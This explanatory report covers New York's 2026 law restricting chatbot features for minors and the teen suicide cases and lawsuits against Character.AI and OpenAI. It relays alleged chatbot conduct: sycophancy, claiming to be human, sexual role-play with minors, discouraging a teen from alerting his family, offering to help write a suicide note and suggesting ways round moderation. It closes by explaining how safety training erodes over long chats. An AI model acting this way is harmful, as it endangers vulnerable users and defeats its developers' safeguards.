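# The tragic incidents Governor Hochul cited when she signed New York's AI chatbot law for minors

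## What Hochul said when she signed the law on 28 October 2026

On 28 October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bars AI chatbots from using twelve kinds of "unsafe" features with users under 18. In her written statement, she gave "too many tragic incidents" as the reason but named none. At the signing, she said a mother in California had written to her about a 16-year-old son who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Press reports from that day don't mention her describing any other case.

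One outlet, The Next Web, reported that Hochul cited Adam Raine, a Californian of that age whose parents have sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The details of the letter match his case, but the fullest report of her remarks does not name the boy.

### The law and the chatbots it covers

An AI companion, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a chatbot that simulates a continuing personal relationship with its user. It can play a friend, a lover or a television character, and users return largely for the company. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, a notice about the state's earlier rules, describes systems that may remember personal details, adjust their personality to suit the user and aim to keep the user engaged.

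A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a tool for any task, from homework to computer code, and its maker does not sell it as a friend. The distinction between general-purpose and companion chatbots depends partly on marketing. A general-purpose chatbot that answers warmly and remembers past conversations can become something like a companion to a teenager who confides in it.

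The new law covers both kinds. Its term "covered AI companion" includes any generative AI system (one that composes its own replies) with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", in the law firm Fox Rothschild's wording. The definition applies regardless of how the company markets the product. The Business Council of New York State, an employers' group, called the definition overly broad in a memo of 9 May and argued that the bill would in effect shut minors out of increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

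The law, S9051-B in the Senate and A10379-C in the Assembly, adds Article 48 to the state's General Business Law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It forbids operators, the people or companies that provide chatbots, to offer unsafe features to any New York user unless an approved method has shown that the user is an adult. *New York sets child safety rules for AI chatbots* (2026), a staff report on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, has the fullest summary of these features. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is human or has feelings, claim a relationship with the child, use flattery, or ask about the child's emotions unprompted. It also may not promote or help with suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, produce sexually explicit material, or encourage the child to keep the conversations secret. Narrowly limited customer-service systems, research and technical-assistance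 tools, and internal business systems are exempt. Operators must offer more than one form of age assurance, which means checking whether a user is a minor. A user's word is enough to show that they are a minor but not that they are an adult. Operators must delete the age data immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, restitution and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

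New York already had a law on AI companions. Article 47 of the General Business Law, in effect since 5 November 2025, requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, refer users to crisis services, and regularly remind them that they are not talking to a human. Hochul sent AI companies an open letter about the law that month, as WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reported. The 2025 law lets a chatbot act as a friend if it gives these reminders and referrals, but the 2026 law forbids it from doing so with users under 18. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), an Associated Press story, Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, sees this as part of a wider move by states from disclosure and crisis protocols to rules on how companies design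 chatbots.

### The letter from California

The best account of what Hochul said aloud is LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, a report for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Hochul said a boy had never told his parents that he meant to harm himself, "but he had spoken to a chatbot about it", and that the chatbot was "actively encouraging him to end his own life". LaCasse does not name the boy, his mother or the product.

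LaCasse quotes Hochul describing the letter but doesn't quote the mother, so it is impossible to tell whether "actively encouraging" was the mother's phrase or Hochul's. Hochul also stated the claim as fact. If the letter came from Adam Raine's mother, the chatbot's role in his death is disputed. His family makes its allegations in a lawsuit, and OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death.

The first evidence that Hochul cited Raine is the Next Web report *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026), which names his case as the one she cited and gives his age, his home state and his use of ChatGPT before his suicide. Stanciuc does not quote Hochul's reference to him or mention the letter. Hochul may have named him at the signing, or Stanciuc may have recognised him from the details.

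The family's part in the campaign makes the identification more likely. Stanciuc adds, citing the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, that Raine's parents campaigned for the New York law. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* quotes their statement on it. "The loss of our son did not need to happen," Matthew and Maria Raine said. They blamed "a harmful relationship with an unregulated AI chatbot" for his death and called the law a significant step forward. A letter from Maria Raine to the governor would fit with this campaigning, but the identification remains an inference, though a strong one.

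Hochul went on to say that the law "will safeguard children from being coached by AI chatbots" to hurt themselves, and that minors would lose access to chatbots that pose as their "friends, boyfriends and girlfriends". Both descriptions match the list of banned features. Her third promise, that chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health, matches the law less closely. According to the Fingerlakes1.com summary, the law restricts certain uses of health or personal information that the chatbot obtained more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. On this reading, the law limits bringing the information up again, and an operator could obey it and still hold the data.

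### The written statement

Hochul's office announced the chatbot law and a law on baby monitors in a single announcement. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026), a Newsday report, quotes two sentences by Hochul about chatbots from the news release. She said that with AI advancing so fast, "there have been too many tragic incidents that should have been prevented". She added that no company should be "peddling chatbots to kids" that encourage self-harm or pretend to be "their friend or more".

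In this passage, Hochul does not mention any child or company, or say how many incidents there were or whether they were all deaths. "Should have been prevented" is a claim about responsibility because it implies that somebody could have stopped the incidents, but she did not say who or how. The governor's office also cited a Common Sense Media survey of how many teenagers use AI companions, which cannot show how often harm follows.

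In the remarks reporters quoted that day, the bill's sponsors were no more specific. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez accused AI companies of profiting from putting chatbots in front of underage users. Assemblymember Alex Bores called the law the strongest in the country against "predatory AI algorithms". James Steyer, the founder and head of Common Sense Media, said in Newsday that chatbots had features that were "dangerous, and even deadly" for children, but he did not cite a case either.

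Reporters added their own examples. Gioino's Fortune story, *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'* (2026), mentions the Raine family's lawsuit and the suits that at least eight states had filed against OpenAI earlier in October. OpenAI responded to the states that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. ABC News also covered the state suits. Neither story attributes these examples to Hochul, and they are not among her stated grounds for the law.

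Gioino's story also differs from the others in two ways. It puts the signing on Tuesday, and it reports Hochul as saying that the incidents "should have been stopped", where Newsday has "prevented". The meaning is the same, but Newsday's wording is better supported because Yanes attributes it to the news release, while Gioino gives no source for hers.

The reports point to Wednesday 28 October 2026 as the day of the signing. Newsday, the Associated Press and Fingerlakes1.com all say that Hochul signed on Wednesday. In *How baby monitors became another battleground over kids and tech*, published in Fortune on Thursday 29 October, Hinchliffe (2026) says that Hochul signed the two bills "yesterday". At the event, which LaCasse dates to the 28th, Hochul spoke of "the bill I signed today". Gioino's story is time-stamped 6:00 on Wednesday morning, hours before Newsday's first report. Perhaps she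 worked from an advance copy of the release, which would explain the wrong day in her story and, if the governor's office later changed a word, the different verb too.

### "New York's mom Governor"

After citing the tragic incidents and before attacking the companies, Hochul says in the statement that she is acting "as New York's mom Governor". She is the first woman to govern the state and has two children. She uses the phrase to present the law as something a parent would do and to ask for trust on that basis, implying that a mother who hears of such deaths would not wait for a study before acting. Fortune used the phrase as a headline.

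Hochul made the same appeal in the rest of her remarks that day. The one case she described came from a letter another mother had sent her about a son who had hidden his intentions from his parents. In her statement on baby monitors, she began with what "no new parent should have to worry" about and told companies that wanted to do business in New York to "put the safety of our kids first".

### The baby monitors and the election

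The second law applies to new baby monitors that send sound or pictures over the internet. Makers must include security features that keep strangers from watching or listening, and must add a warning label. These rules take effect 90 days after the signing, in late January 2027. Hochul said the public had learned earlier in the year of more than one million monitors whose feeds anyone could view "by just clicking onto a website", according to News 12 Westchester's *Hochul signs bills to fight baby monitor hacking, AI chatbot dangers* (2026). The state also pointed to tests by the security firm Rapid7, which graded nine monitors from eight companies. Gioino reports that eight monitors got an F and the ninth got a D.

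Hinchliffe found the pairing odd, since baby monitors had hardly been near the top of the legislative agenda, and thought the two bills together looked like a crackdown on technology companies from every side. Hochul and her office also offered different kinds of evidence for the two bills, citing a count of exposed devices and a set of failed tests for the monitors, and the survey of teenagers' use and the letter for chatbots.

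Hochul signed the law six days before the election on 3 November. She was running for re-election and, in Gioino's account, had made reining in the big technology companies a main part of her campaign. She presented the chatbot law as a successor to the SAFE for Kids Act, an earlier New York law that regulates addictive social media feeds for minors. A photograph in BKReader shows her speaking on the day of the signing at a summit organised by Common Sense Media. Luscombe (2026), in *'Social Media on Steroids.' Advocates for Children Call for Guardrails Around AI*, lists Chelsea Clinton and the former surgeon general Vivek Murthy among the participants. The audience was friendly, as Common Sense Media (2026) had been working for the bill for more than a year when the legislature passed it in June.

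The timing suited Hochul, but the campaign cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2025 law was already in force a year before the vote. Wilson (2026) reports in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* that three weeks after the vote she signed a ban on toys with built-in AI chatbots and said AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address, the governor's annual speech to the legislature.

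## The deaths of Juliana Peralta and Sewell Setzer and the lawsuits against Character.AI

The bill's supporters cited more cases than the one Hochul described at the signing. Common Sense Media's *Advanced AI Chatbots*, a fact sheet for New York legislators, mentions "real-world harm to kids" and refers readers to "the stories of Sewell, Adam, Juliana, and Sam". Adam is Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT. Sewell Setzer III of Florida and Juliana Peralta of Colorado used Character.AI, and their parents sued the company behind it. Hochul does not name either of them in any report of the signing.

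### How a role-play companion app works

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left their engineering jobs at Google to found its maker, Character Technologies, in November 2021, and the company released the app about a year later. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, described how the app works in a May 2025 order. Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, gave the US Senate a copy of the order with her statement, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025).

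A user picks a ready-made character or creates one by entering a name, a description and a longer "definition", which can include sample dialogue. A large language model, a program that composes text by predicting what is likely to come next, writes every character's lines. Each time the user sends a message, an app of this kind gives the model that message, the character's description and earlier parts of the conversation, and the model continues the scene. This is why a character can seem to remember a promise or a pet name. Users can also write a "persona" for themselves, which affects how the characters address them. Sewell had several, including one called Daenero.

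A character's description influences what the model writes but doesn't fully control it. For Garcia's lawsuit, a tester registered as a 13-year-old and created a character with the instruction that she would never kiss anyone or be sexual. After a few exchanges, the character "kissed" the tester. Garcia's lawyers used such tests to argue that the company, not the users who create characters, controlled what the characters wrote.

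The app also looks and sounds like an exchange of text messages with a person. Typing dots appear while the model prepares a reply, and the replies contain stammers and sounds such as "Uhm". Garcia alleges that many characters insisted they were real people when users asked. The company described its characters as "human-like" and said they "feel alive", according to *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*, an October 2024 Associated Press story on ABC News. It also displayed a notice above the chats saying that everything the characters said was made up.

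Developers can also adjust a model to favour replies that keep users talking. Garcia told the senators that Character.AI had done this through sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and through a memory that built up a psychological profile of each child. The company could benefit from long conversations because it sold a premium version for $9.99 a month and, Garcia alleges, used the chats to train its models. Her lawyers say that nearly two million people used the app each day in 2023, for an average of two hours. These figures show that users found the app absorbing, but not how the company trained the model. In a sworn declaration, Shazeer referred to "millions of customers who loved the product".

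### Sewell Setzer

Sewell was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI on 14 April 2023. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024. Garcia sued in October 2024 and describes her case as the first in the United States to hold an AI company responsible for a suicide. Most of the public detail comes from her complaint and Conway's summary of it. Conway had to assume the allegations were true because she was deciding whether to dismiss the case at the outset, so her summary is not a finding that they are true.

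According to the complaint, Sewell tried many characters, including a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist", but mainly talked to two based on queens from *Game of Thrones* and its prequel. He told one, Daenerys, that he felt meaningless in a cruel world but would keep living so that they could be together. It asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women's romantic interest. The other, Rhaenyra, called him "child" during a sexual role-play. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without Daenerys and felt he had fallen in love.

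His parents noticed a change within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his room, left the school basketball team and did worse in class. They took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and suspected social media. Garcia believes the app caused the decline. The timing fits, but a boy who was becoming depressed for other reasons might also have spent more time with a sympathetic character. No court has heard the medical evidence needed to decide between these explanations or to determine how far both were true.

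The complaint also alleges that after Sewell wrote about suicide, the Daenerys chatbot repeatedly returned to the subject, asked whether he had a plan, and answered one of his doubts in a way that his mother reads as urging him on. Garcia told the Senate that the chatbot never said it was not human or advised him to talk to someone who could help, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult.

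On 23 February 2024, after trouble at school, Sewell's parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He found it five days later and wrote to Daenerys that he would "come home" to her. The chatbot asked him to do so, and he died shortly afterwards. His mother took this as encouragement to die. None of the lines Conway quotes from this last exchange mentions death, so his mother's interpretation depends on the earlier conversations and on messages that the public cannot see. Sewell sent one of those messages to the character minutes before his death, and his mother's lawyers called it their most significant evidence so far. The words are blacked out in the public copy of their filing. Garcia said in September 2025 that she had not been able to read them because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

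### Juliana Peralta

Juliana, from Thornton, Colorado, was 13 when she died by suicide on 8 November 2023, almost four months before Sewell. Her case became public much later. Her parents sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in September 2025. Law360 tracks the case as *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

Juliana Peralta's mother, Cynthia Montoya, describes her as an honour-roll student who loved art and was used to praise from her teachers. Juliana was feeling isolated when she began confiding in a Character.AI chatbot called Hero, according to The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025), the first detailed report of the case. *Incident 1209*, the AI Incident Database's record of the allegations, states that they talked daily for three months.

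Her parents allege that Hero drew her away from other people. Engadget's *Another lawsuit blames an AI company of complicity in a teenager's suicide* reports that it expressed empathy and loyalty. According to Tangermann's *Teenage Nightmare*, the parents say it convinced her that it was "better than human friends" and discouraged her from seeking help. They also accuse the app of sexual abuse. The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025) reports the claim that chatbots discussed sexually explicit matters with her and another 13-year-old from Colorado, whose family sued at the same time.

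The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), the firm that represented the families, says Juliana told only the chatbots about her suicidal thoughts. She allegedly told them several times that she planned to take her life, and they offered no resources for help. Montoya told CBS News that when Juliana wrote that she wanted to die, Hero told her not to talk like that and said it cared about her and would always be there. To Montoya, this was "no different than her telling the wall".

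On this account, Hero gave Juliana comforting replies and did not encourage her to die, whereas Hochul said the chatbot in the California letter had encouraged suicide. Her parents' complaint is that a child repeatedly told a commercial product about her suicidal intentions and nothing in it put her in touch with a person. The comforting replies may have made this worse if, as her parents believe, they gave her a reason to confide in Hero rather than in her family. There is less public evidence than in Sewell's case, because Juliana's case settled within four months and most of what is known comes from her parents and their lawyers.

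### The New York family

One of the families who sued Character Technologies lives in New York. Law360 follows their case as *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. It concerns a 15-year-old girl from Saratoga County, called "Nina" by her lawyers. They filed the case in the federal court for the Northern District of New York at the same time as the two Colorado cases.

Nina loved storytelling, and her mother thought the chatbots were meant to help with creative writing. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center, the chatbots instead drew her into sexually explicit role-play and created a false sense of connection, and she withdrew from family and friends. In December 2024, her mother read about Sewell's death and permanently blocked the app. Nina attempted suicide but survived. She had written that the bots made her feel loved. Her lawyers said that by the time of the lawsuit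 she had stopped using Character.AI and was back to her old self.

Common Sense Media's list omits Nina, even though her case was the closest to home for the legislators in Albany. Her family sued under initials, which may explain the omission.

Both Nina and Sewell reached a crisis after a parent cut off their access to the app. The families' lawyers treat this as a sign of dependence on it. Neither mother could have known from the app's age rating what the chatbots were writing, so the timing doesn't mean that the parents should have left that access in place. Apple's store listed Character.AI as suitable for children of 12 until the summer of 2024.

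### What the companies argued

Character Technologies has said little in court about the conversations. When it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case, it argued mainly that the law did not allow such a lawsuit, regardless of what the chatbots had written.

Character.AI's broadest argument was that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, barred Garcia's lawsuit. The company compared her case to earlier lawsuits by parents who blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons. "The medium makes no difference; the First Amendment bars such claims," its lawyer Jonathan Blavin wrote, according to Courthouse News. The company also argued that the strict rules for defective products did not apply because the app was a service, and that it had no special relationship with Sewell that would oblige it to protect him from harming himself.

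Google's main defence was that Character.AI was another company's product. Two Texas families alleged in a lawsuit that the chatbots had sexually abused their children and encouraged self-harm and violence. In response, Google stressed that it was separate from Character.AI, and its spokesman José Castañeda told reporters in December 2024 that user safety was "a top concern", according to Michigan Public (2024). In Garcia's case, Google argued that it had only invested in Character Technologies and sold it computing services.

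Garcia described a much closer connection. She alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas had developed the underlying technology at Google, which refused to release their earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, because of the company's safety and fairness policies. Google later supplied the startup with computing power. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's model and rehire both founders. Shazeer denied part of this under oath, saying that Character.AI's model contained no Google trade secrets, code or data, and that Microsoft and Oracle had provided most of the company's computing power until March 2023.

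### The May 2025 ruling

Conway rejected most of the companies' arguments and let the case go ahead. She dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell rather than Garcia.

Conway first accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer vendor who had challenged a limit on which young people could buy beer, because a seller can often defend its customers' rights. But the company still had to show that the chatbots' output was speech. It had pointed to video games and social media, both of which the First Amendment protects, without explaining which features the chatbots shared with them. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas, and a social media site's choice of posts can express its owners' views.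 Conway doubted that a person makes any such choice when a language model generates a reply. She drew on an opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked a similar question about companies that let AI decide which posts to remove.

Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, so the company could have raised the question again with evidence about how the model works. Payne (2025), in *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, wrote that the judge had rejected the free-speech defence "at least for now".

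The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's analysis "cursory" and says courts have for decades dismissed similar lawsuits over other media. The objection has some force, because people read a chatbot's replies for their meaning, much as they read a novel, and a right to receive speech offers little protection if a court can put off deciding whether the replies are speech. But Conway did not have to settle that question to let the case continue, and FIRE notes that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to immediately appeal a refusal to dismiss.

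Conway allowed Garcia to bring product liability claims over the app's design but not over what the characters expressed, because courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products. The alleged design defects she cited included the lack of an age check or a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a car, because the harm Garcia alleges came through the words that the design produced. But Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

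JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University who opposes any use of strict liability for AI. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm a defective product causes even if it took reasonable care. McGinnis argues that courts see the injury but cannot weigh it against benefits spread across many other users, and so may discourage useful systems. His argument does not defeat Garcia's negligence claim, which depends on carelessness. Conway let that claim proceed too, because Garcia had alleged that the companies knew of the risks before they released the app and were in a position to control them.

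The judge also allowed the claims against Google to continue. If Garcia's allegations were true, Google might be liable as the maker of a component and for knowingly helping to distribute a defective product.

### Character.AI's limits on minors

On 29 October 2025, with these lawsuits pending, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 from 24 November. The change came almost two years after Juliana's death and a year before Hochul signed the New York law. As announced, it removed the kind of conversation that all these families had complained about.

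Minors could still use other parts of the app. The Kentucky Attorney General pointed out in a later lawsuit that the company had added Stories, a feature that let users under 18 set up scenes between chatbots, and alleged that these included explicit and romantic scenes. The limits were also voluntary and did not bind the company's competitors.

### The settlements and what no court decided

A court filing on 7 January 2026 disclosed that Character Technologies, its founders and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. The agreements cover Juliana's case, Nina's, the other Colorado girl's and the Texas families'. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the agreements as "in principle", and MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents*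 (2026) reports that the parties asked the courts to put the cases on hold. The filings did not give the terms, and judges still had to approve the settlements, the Associated Press (2026) noted. About a week later, Character.AI and the families' lawyers issued a joint statement promising to keep working together on safety for young people.

Because the cases settled, no jury heard evidence on whether Character.AI caused or contributed to either death. That would have included cross-examination of the company's engineers about how they had trained the characters, and medical experts' attempts to separate the app's effects from the children's other difficulties. The two sides in Garcia's case stopped gathering evidence four months before the 4 May 2026 deadline. Conway never returned to whether the chatbots' output is protected speech, and no court decided whether Google knew the app was dangerous,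 which Garcia would have had to prove to hold Google liable for helping Character Technologies.

Some of these questions may still reach a trial. On 8 January 2026, the day after the settlement filing, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, accusing it of preying on children and leading them to self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reported that it was the first case by a state over harm from a chatbot. By May, Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) described a shift among state attorneys general from questioning AI companies to suing them.

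## The death of Adam Raine and the lawsuit against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who lived in California with his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, and three siblings, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, at first for homework. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. The case influenced the New York bill more than any other. Maria Raine campaigned for the bill in Albany, and she probably wrote the letter that Hochul described at the signing.

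*OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The Raines want damages. They also want a court order requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages, refuse requests for self-harm methods and warn users that they could become psychologically dependent, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade magazine.

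The fullest public account of Adam's chats is the *First Amended Complaint*, which his family's lawyers at Edelson PC filed in autumn 2025. The lawyers chose the passages it quotes, and the public cannot check how well they represent the full chats because OpenAI gave the court the complete transcripts under seal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

### From homework to confidences

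In September 2024, Adam asked ChatGPT about geometry, chemical symbols and Spanish verbs. The next month he used it to study California's driving rules. He asked which universities were hardest to get into and whether a biochemistry degree could lead to medical school, and he talked about music, Brazilian jiu-jitsu and Japanese fantasy comics. According to Edelson PC, ChatGPT praised his curiosity throughout and kept offering to continue.

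Late that autumn, Adam began telling ChatGPT about his feelings. He said that he was lonely, bored and anxious, and that his dog and his grandmother had recently died and he felt nothing. ChatGPT explained that numbness can be the brain's way of protecting itself after a loss, and offered to talk more. His parents complain that it did not suggest seeing a mental health professional. Taken alone, these replies are mild, and Adam was still writing that he lived for his family and wanted to see how their lives unfolded. Another reply from the same period is harder to defend. When he wrote that knowing he could end his life calmed him, ChatGPT allegedly answered that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch".

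The Raines allege that by January 2025 ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with their son. They say that in March it recognised injuries in photographs he uploaded but continued the conversation, and that in April it helped him plan his death.

They also accuse ChatGPT of drawing him away from people who could have helped. After Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. Another time, he wrote that he wanted to leave something out in his room so that somebody would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." This exchange is especially damaging because Adam had described a way of getting help from his family and ChatGPT discouraged it.

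Five days before his death, Adam told ChatGPT that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. It answered that he did not owe them his survival and offered to help him write a note. In the last conversation, the Raines allege, it commented on his preparations and said his wish to die was not weakness. It also urged him to talk before he did anything final. The family's lawyers see that line as another attempt to keep him engaged, while OpenAI could present it as an attempt to delay him. A jury would see the surrounding messages in full, and those will affect which reading is more convincing.

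### How often ChatGPT mentioned suicide

OpenAI's moderation software scored each message for signs of self-harm, and the lawyers at Edelson PC rely heavily on such records. They count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. The software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. By March 2025, Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, often until after two in the morning.

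Some press reports give a higher ratio. Nolan (2025), in *AI chatbots are harming young people. Regulators are scrambling to keep up*, wrote that, according to the lawsuit, ChatGPT brought up suicide at twelve times Adam's rate. Gioino repeated the figure in the Fortune story about the new law, linking to Nolan's story. The complaint does not support that figure. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reported the counts of 213 and 1,275 the day after the family sued, so the lower ratio predates the amended complaint.

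The six-to-one ratio does not mean that ChatGPT brought up suicide six times as often as Adam did. The lawyers counted mentions, and a chatbot usually writes far more than its user. A referral to the national Suicide & Crisis Lifeline would also add a mention if the software counted the name. The rise in flagged messages is better evidence for the family because it suggests that OpenAI's own systems were detecting a worsening crisis for months.

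### Memory, flattery and the rules on self-harm

Adam used GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI released in May 2024. The Raines blame several of its features, including memory, which saved details from one conversation for use in later ones. OpenAI turned memory on by default, and Adam left it on. It recorded that he was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". The Raines' lawyers say that ChatGPT used what it had stored about his values, tastes and beliefs to write replies that would appeal to him. They also object to ChatGPT's human manner, quoting its promise to be there with the "same voice, same stillness, always ready".

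Edelson PC claims that GPT-4o was sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with Adam even when he was in danger. As evidence, it quotes OpenAI's admission that the model "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI was explaining an update released in late April 2025, about two weeks after Adam died. The admission shows that the company could make a model too agreeable by accident, but it is only indirect evidence about the version Adam used, and the quoted chats are more direct evidence.

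The allegation about weakened safeguards concerns OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT. From July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required the chatbot to refuse requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. In conversations about mental health, the model was now supposed to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them crisis resources, but not "change or quit the conversation". A revision on 12 February 2025, two months before Adam's death, left suicide and self-harm off the list of disallowed content and placed them under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations, although the model still "must not encourage or enable self-harm".

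The Raines argue that OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking. They point out that ChatGPT still flatly refused to reproduce copyrighted books. Adam's use rose after the February revision, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. The 2022 guidelines, as quoted in the complaint, covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". The lawyers treat this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but a boy who says he feels hopeless is not clearly asking for such content. A Model Spec describes what the company intends, and it changes what a chatbot writes only once the company trains or instructs the model accordingly. Outsiders do not know when OpenAI did so. Adam's growing use of the chatbot may have been both a cause and a result of his worsening state. Still, it is strange to instruct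 a product that cannot call a parent or a doctor never to leave the conversation, and the family's lawyers can fairly ask who decided on this and why.

The Raines say OpenAI made all this worse by rushing. According to them, Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o up to 13 May 2024, a day before Google was due to present a new model, and OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week. They quote an unnamed employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

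### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. The company called Adam's death "a tragedy" but said that a full reading of his chats showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said Adam had told the chatbot about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he first used it. The same day, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) to handle such cases with "care, transparency, and respect".

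The family's own complaint supports part of this, quoting Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The two sides therefore seem to disagree less about whether he was already at risk than about how ChatGPT affected him. An earlier illness would not clear OpenAI if the chatbot made his death more likely, but it makes that harder to prove, because the family's lawyers must separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in his life.

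OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Storyboard18, citing The Washington Post, reports a smaller number from the family's side, 74 alerts about suicide hotlines between December and April. The figures are compatible, since OpenAI's also includes advice to turn to people Adam trusted. Neither figure shows whether the advice was adequate. When a chatbot refers a boy to a hotline and then resumes the same conversation, it teaches him that he can ignore the referral.

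MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said Adam told ChatGPT in his last days and weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. This makes other people's responses part of the case. It also complicates the family's claim that the chatbot isolated him, although ChatGPT could still have discouraged him from seeking help even if he sought it elsewhere.

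OpenAI's remaining defence, as The Decoder summarises it, is that Adam violated the terms of use, deliberately worked around the safety filters and disguised his intentions. The Raines allege that ChatGPT itself suggested ways around its content moderation, Nolan reports. If the transcripts confirm this, the defence is much weaker. The terms of use are a weak protection in any case, because ChatGPT had recorded Adam's age and continued to serve him. Eli Wade-Scott, one of the family's lawyers, told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability and that ChatGPT "was the last thing that Adam talked to before he ended his life".

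### Why safeguards can fail in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about users in distress. The company wrote that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", as Enterprise AI World quotes it. The post said, for example, that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. This closely resembles what the Raines say happened to their son.

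The passage doesn't explain the effect, but the way language models work suggests several causes. During safety training, developers show a model many dangerous requests and reward it for refusing or for referring the user to help. The model develops a strong tendency to answer similar requests the same way, but it doesn't look up a rule before each reply, so stronger influences on the reply can override that tendency.

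Those influences grow with the conversation, because the model processes the earlier messages and any saved memories again for each reply. Near the start, a message about suicide has little before it and closely resembles the training examples, but after hundreds of messages the same words follow a long, intimate exchange in which the chatbot has acted as a loyal confidant. Because the model has learned to continue text consistently, its next reply tends to match the tone of its earlier ones. A single bad reply also becomes part of the input for all later ones. For example, if the model has treated a question as being for a story, it is more likely to keep doing so.

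Developers can train a model on long conversations too, but these are expensive to produce and grade, and they can develop in far more ways than short ones. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. In a very long chat, the system may drop or shorten the oldest messages, so a clear statement of intent can disappear while the affectionate tone of recent messages remains.

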